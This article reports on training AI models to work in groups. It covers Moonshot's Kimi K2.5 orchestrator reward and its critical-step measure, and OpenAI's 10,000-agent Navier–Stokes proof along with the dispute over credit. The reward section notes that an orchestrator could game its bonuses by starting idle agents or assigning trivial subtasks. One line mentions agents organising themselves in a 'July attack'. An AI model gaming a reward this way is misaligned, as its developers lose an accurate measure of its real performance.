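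Nearly all the agents also ran on the same model, so they were not strangers to each other as the players of Cat & Dog were. METR noticed that they immediately understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, and suggests that similar models with similar tasks may share enough context to fill in the rest. Agents from several developers would have had to establish that shared understanding first.

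## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and how models are trained to work in groups

OpenAI believes that the agents that left notes for each other in May had learned to do this in multi-agent training. In September 2026, the company deliberately used such cooperation when it put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI has published little about how it trains models to cooperate, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has described its own method.

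### Why it is hard to reward a group

Reinforcement learning strengthens the steps that led to a reward, but in a group it is hard to tell which steps those were, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose an orchestrator asks three agents for the founding dates of three companies so that it can name the oldest. One agent gets its date wrong, but the orchestrator still names the right company. Rewarding the whole group would reinforce the mistake along with the good work. If the mistake had changed the answer, the two agents that got their dates right would have lost their reward too.

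Moonshot's solution, described in its model report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is to train only the orchestrator. The other agents run on earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. Training treats their replies like search engine results, which may be wrong but which the orchestrator has to work with. It rewards or penalises only the orchestrator's own decisions, such as what to delegate.

The orchestrator also has to discover that delegating is worthwhile. At first it will probably write vague assignments and combine the results badly, so it earns more by doing the whole task itself. Training then reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator never gets enough practice at delegating to become good at it. Moonshot calls this serial collapse, and tries to prevent it with a reward in three parts:

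reward = w₁ × bonus for starting agents + w₂ × rate of finished subtasks + quality of the final result

The first bonus gets the orchestrator to try delegating. The orchestrator could collect it by starting dozens of agents with nothing useful to do, so the second bonus rewards subtasks that the agents complete. An orchestrator could presumably still earn both by handing out trivial subtasks, but Moonshot gradually reduces w₁ and w₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counts.

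Moonshot also limits how long a task may take, measured in what it calls critical steps. A task proceeds in stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a batch of agents that work at the same time. Then

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest agent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three agents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 steps, although the orchestrator and agents took 63 in total. Splitting the longest job evenly between two agents would reduce the count to 21. Adding an agent with a five-step job would not change the count, so starting agents for their own sake brings no advantage. But the measure ignores the total amount of computation. Nine agents can do useless work without penalty as long as the slowest one finishes early enough.

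Moonshot wrote training tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The instructions did not tell the model to work in parallel. As training went on, the orchestrator ran more agents at once and its answers became more accurate.

### What Kimi K2.5 gained

Moonshot compared groups led by K2.5 with K2.5 working alone. BrowseComp tests the ability to answer hard research questions using the web, and WideSearch tests the ability to collect many facts from different sources.

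| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test for groups | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

Most of the group's lead of 17.8 percentage points on BrowseComp seems to come from keeping each agent's context short, which a better harness can also do for one agent. A lone agent gained 14.3 of those points by discarding its accumulated history when its context grew too long. On WideSearch the lone agent had no such help, and according to the Kimi website, Moonshot counted a task as failed if it outgrew the context window.

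The groups probably also used more computing. On BrowseComp, every agent the orchestrator started could take up to 100 steps, but a count of critical steps includes only the slowest agent in each batch. It is clearer that groups saved time. On WideSearch, they reached a given quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, and saved the most time when the required quality was highest.

In *SwarmBench*, an independent test of orchestrators, K2.5 ran more agents at once than any other model, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Agents that wait for each other or repeat work raise the number running without speeding up the task. K2.5 evidently delegates readily, but that doesn't make it the best at deciding what to delegate.

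Moonshot's results also don't show how much the training contributed, because they compare a group of agents with a single agent, not a trained orchestrator with an untrained one. The tests resemble the training tasks, too. Moonshot's own test consists of searching the web, downloading files, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts, and only the last of these is clearly different from the training. An orchestrator that does well here has learned to divide up research, but it might still be unable to resolve a disagreement between two agents about the design of a program. Other researchers would find it hard to investigate further because Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out.

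### From written roles to trained habits

Before such training, people usually organised the agents by writing prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its Claude Research tool. Engineers defined separate agents for searching and for citations, and specified how many agents to start. The arrangement beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90% on Anthropic's internal test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens.

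Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, expected such prompts to disappear, just as training had removed the need to tell a model to "think step by step". A model can choose the roles after seeing the task, whereas a designer has to fix them in advance. Epoch predicted that within a year or two developers would announce models trained to coordinate, and K2.5 appeared about six months later. It expected large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared context. It believes most economically valuable tasks can be divided in this way, but says the actual share is unknown.

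OpenAI's agents learn to write to each other, while Moonshot's helpers report only to the orchestrator. Noam Brown found this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Because of this earlier training, they seemed to favour working by themselves, as Moonshot's orchestrators did for a different reason. Brown attributes the eventual success mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. He has not explained what else changed, so outsiders cannot compare the training tasks with the agents' later work.

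Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that the "Bitter Lesson" changed his mind about whether people must design these organisations. The lesson is the repeated discovery in AI research that better learning and more computing overtake carefully designed rules. His main example is the Navier–Stokes run. He argues that no manager could have decided which of the agents' 2.7 million messages mattered, and that OpenAI supplied only a thin structure within which the agents organised themselves. Part of that claim can be checked against OpenAI's own description of the run.

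### From 100 agents to 10,000

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. A solver can prove any one of four official statements. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth, and under C and D it can break down.

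According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started training a new internal model on 28 August, and it did unusually well on mathematics. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they launched agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few other hard questions. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Brown, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

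The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. They first succeeded on a supposedly easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that such a fluid can break down even when no outside force acts on it.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents running at once produced a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step.

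The Euler result took about 50 of the 88 hours, so the agents concentrated on Navier–Stokes for at most about 38 hours. The run involved an enormous amount of work but was shorter than the compiler or browser projects. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so unless the messages were extremely long, most of the writing was the agents' own reasoning and calculation.

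OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price, though the internal model may cost more or less to run.

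### What people did

The agents found the proof, but people at OpenAI made several decisions that shaped the search:

- They chose the problems.
- They gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so agents were looking for a breakdown from the start.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches.
- After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it, and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts.
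- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

This list is short for a project with thousands of workers, which supports Mollick's view that nobody designed an organisation chart. But it includes the most important change of plan, when people decided that the agents' Euler result justified dropping five other famous problems. The groups also depended on people to exchange ideas, although Codex did the summarising.

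People did not direct the agents within each group, and could not have directed 10,000 of them by hand. OpenAI did not describe how the agents divided the work. They may have formed teams with coordinators, as agents did in the July attack, or most may have tried ideas separately and read about each other's best results. Both would fit the number of messages, but only the first would show that the agents could organise a large plan. The run is so far good evidence that a group this size can be productive, but much weaker evidence about how well it can manage itself.

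### Where the proof stands

The Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove, according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told the magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the institute had not accepted it. By early October the institute had still not formally accepted the proof, although Mollick writes that it appears to consider the matter settled. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

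Credit is more contentious. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for nearly a year using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Rumours of their progress prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

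The pair had kept drafts in Codex, so Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. He said he was making no accusation. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, though possible, that records of the pair's sessions, stripped of identifying details, contributed to improving its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the affair as a test of whether scientists can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

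### How new the proof was

The dispute also matters for judging generalisation, because training on the pair's drafts would be a form of contamination. How much the drafts could have helped depends on which part of the proof was new.

Newton's second law connects the motion of a fluid with the forces on it. Rearranged, the Navier–Stokes equations say that, for each unit of mass,

outside force = acceleration − push from pressure − drag from viscosity

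One can therefore choose a motion that breaks down and calculate the outside force needed to produce it. Normally that force also becomes irregular or infinite, which the Millennium problem does not allow. The hard part is finding a motion in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had already come close. They built flows that break down by adding together an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of those forces could be irregular. OpenAI's agents found a solution with a smooth total force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape, spinning faster as it shrinks.

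According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI and the pair working with AI tools relied heavily on the two Spanish mathematicians' work. The agents therefore completed an approach that people had developed. Most human mathematicians do the same, and specialists who knew the approach had not managed the last step for Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster and Alpöge, however, appear to have taken the corresponding step for the Euler equations before OpenAI's run began. If their drafts were in the training data, the model may have learned the crucial idea from them. It would still have had to deal with viscosity, which even in tiny amounts profoundly changes how a fluid behaves. The pair say they also have a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but nobody has verified it. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. Comparing the proofs could show how closely the ideas are related,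 but only OpenAI's training records could show whether the model was trained on the drafts.

Even on the least favourable assumption, the agents did more than recall an answer, because nobody had published a solution. The question had been open since Jean Leray's work in 1934. The result is stronger evidence of generalisation than the compiler or the Bun port, where the agents could follow existing programs. It shows that language models can extend known methods to a result that experts had failed to reach, at least in a subject with a large literature.

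### Whether the group mattered

Brown attributes the result mainly to OpenAI having trained a very powerful model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI has not tried a smaller group because such runs are expensive.

Brown knows the system well, and as the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent research he has little reason to play down the group's importance. But his remark is good publicity for the model. His 10% is an impression that no experiment supports, and it is unclear what a percentage of credit would mean if success required both the group and a model this strong.

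The Euler result is the best evidence for Brown's view. Nearly 100 agents solved a famous open problem in about two days, so this model did not need thousands of agents to produce new mathematics. Their solution then became part of the prompts for the larger group, so some of what the 10,000 achieved came from a small team.

If Ord's estimate of diminishing returns applied to this model, a group a tenth of the size would have taken three to five times as long, or about 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours. A single agent would have needed between one and six years. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate comes from a weaker model and the group did not have 10,000 agents for the whole 88 hours. But they show how Brown could be right about the source of the ideas even if the group was the reason the result came in September rather than years later.

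They also assume that a lone agent would finish eventually. OpenAI could test this by giving one regularly restarted agent, a group of 100 agents and a group of 1,000 the same total number of tokens and the same hints. The test should cover several open problems, since a single success or failure on Navier–Stokes could be luck.

### Problems without a proof checker

A written mathematical proof is unusually easy to check. The institute had defined the problem in 2000, so the agents did not have to work out what their users wanted.

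Lean was less help in choosing what to try, because GPT-6 Astra wrote the formal version only after the agents had found the proof. Checking a finished proof doesn't help anyone decide which of a hundred unfinished approaches deserves more work. The agents and the people guiding them must have made many such judgements, but they could test them by working through the mathematics, where it is usually possible to find the step at which a calculation fails.

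A plan to shorten a hospital's waiting lists has no such test. Agents could check the arithmetic and the staff rotas, but not whether doctors would accept the new schedule or whether patients would miss more appointments. Ten thousand agents might agree on a bad plan as easily as on a good one, and the hospital would have to follow the plan for months to find out which it was.
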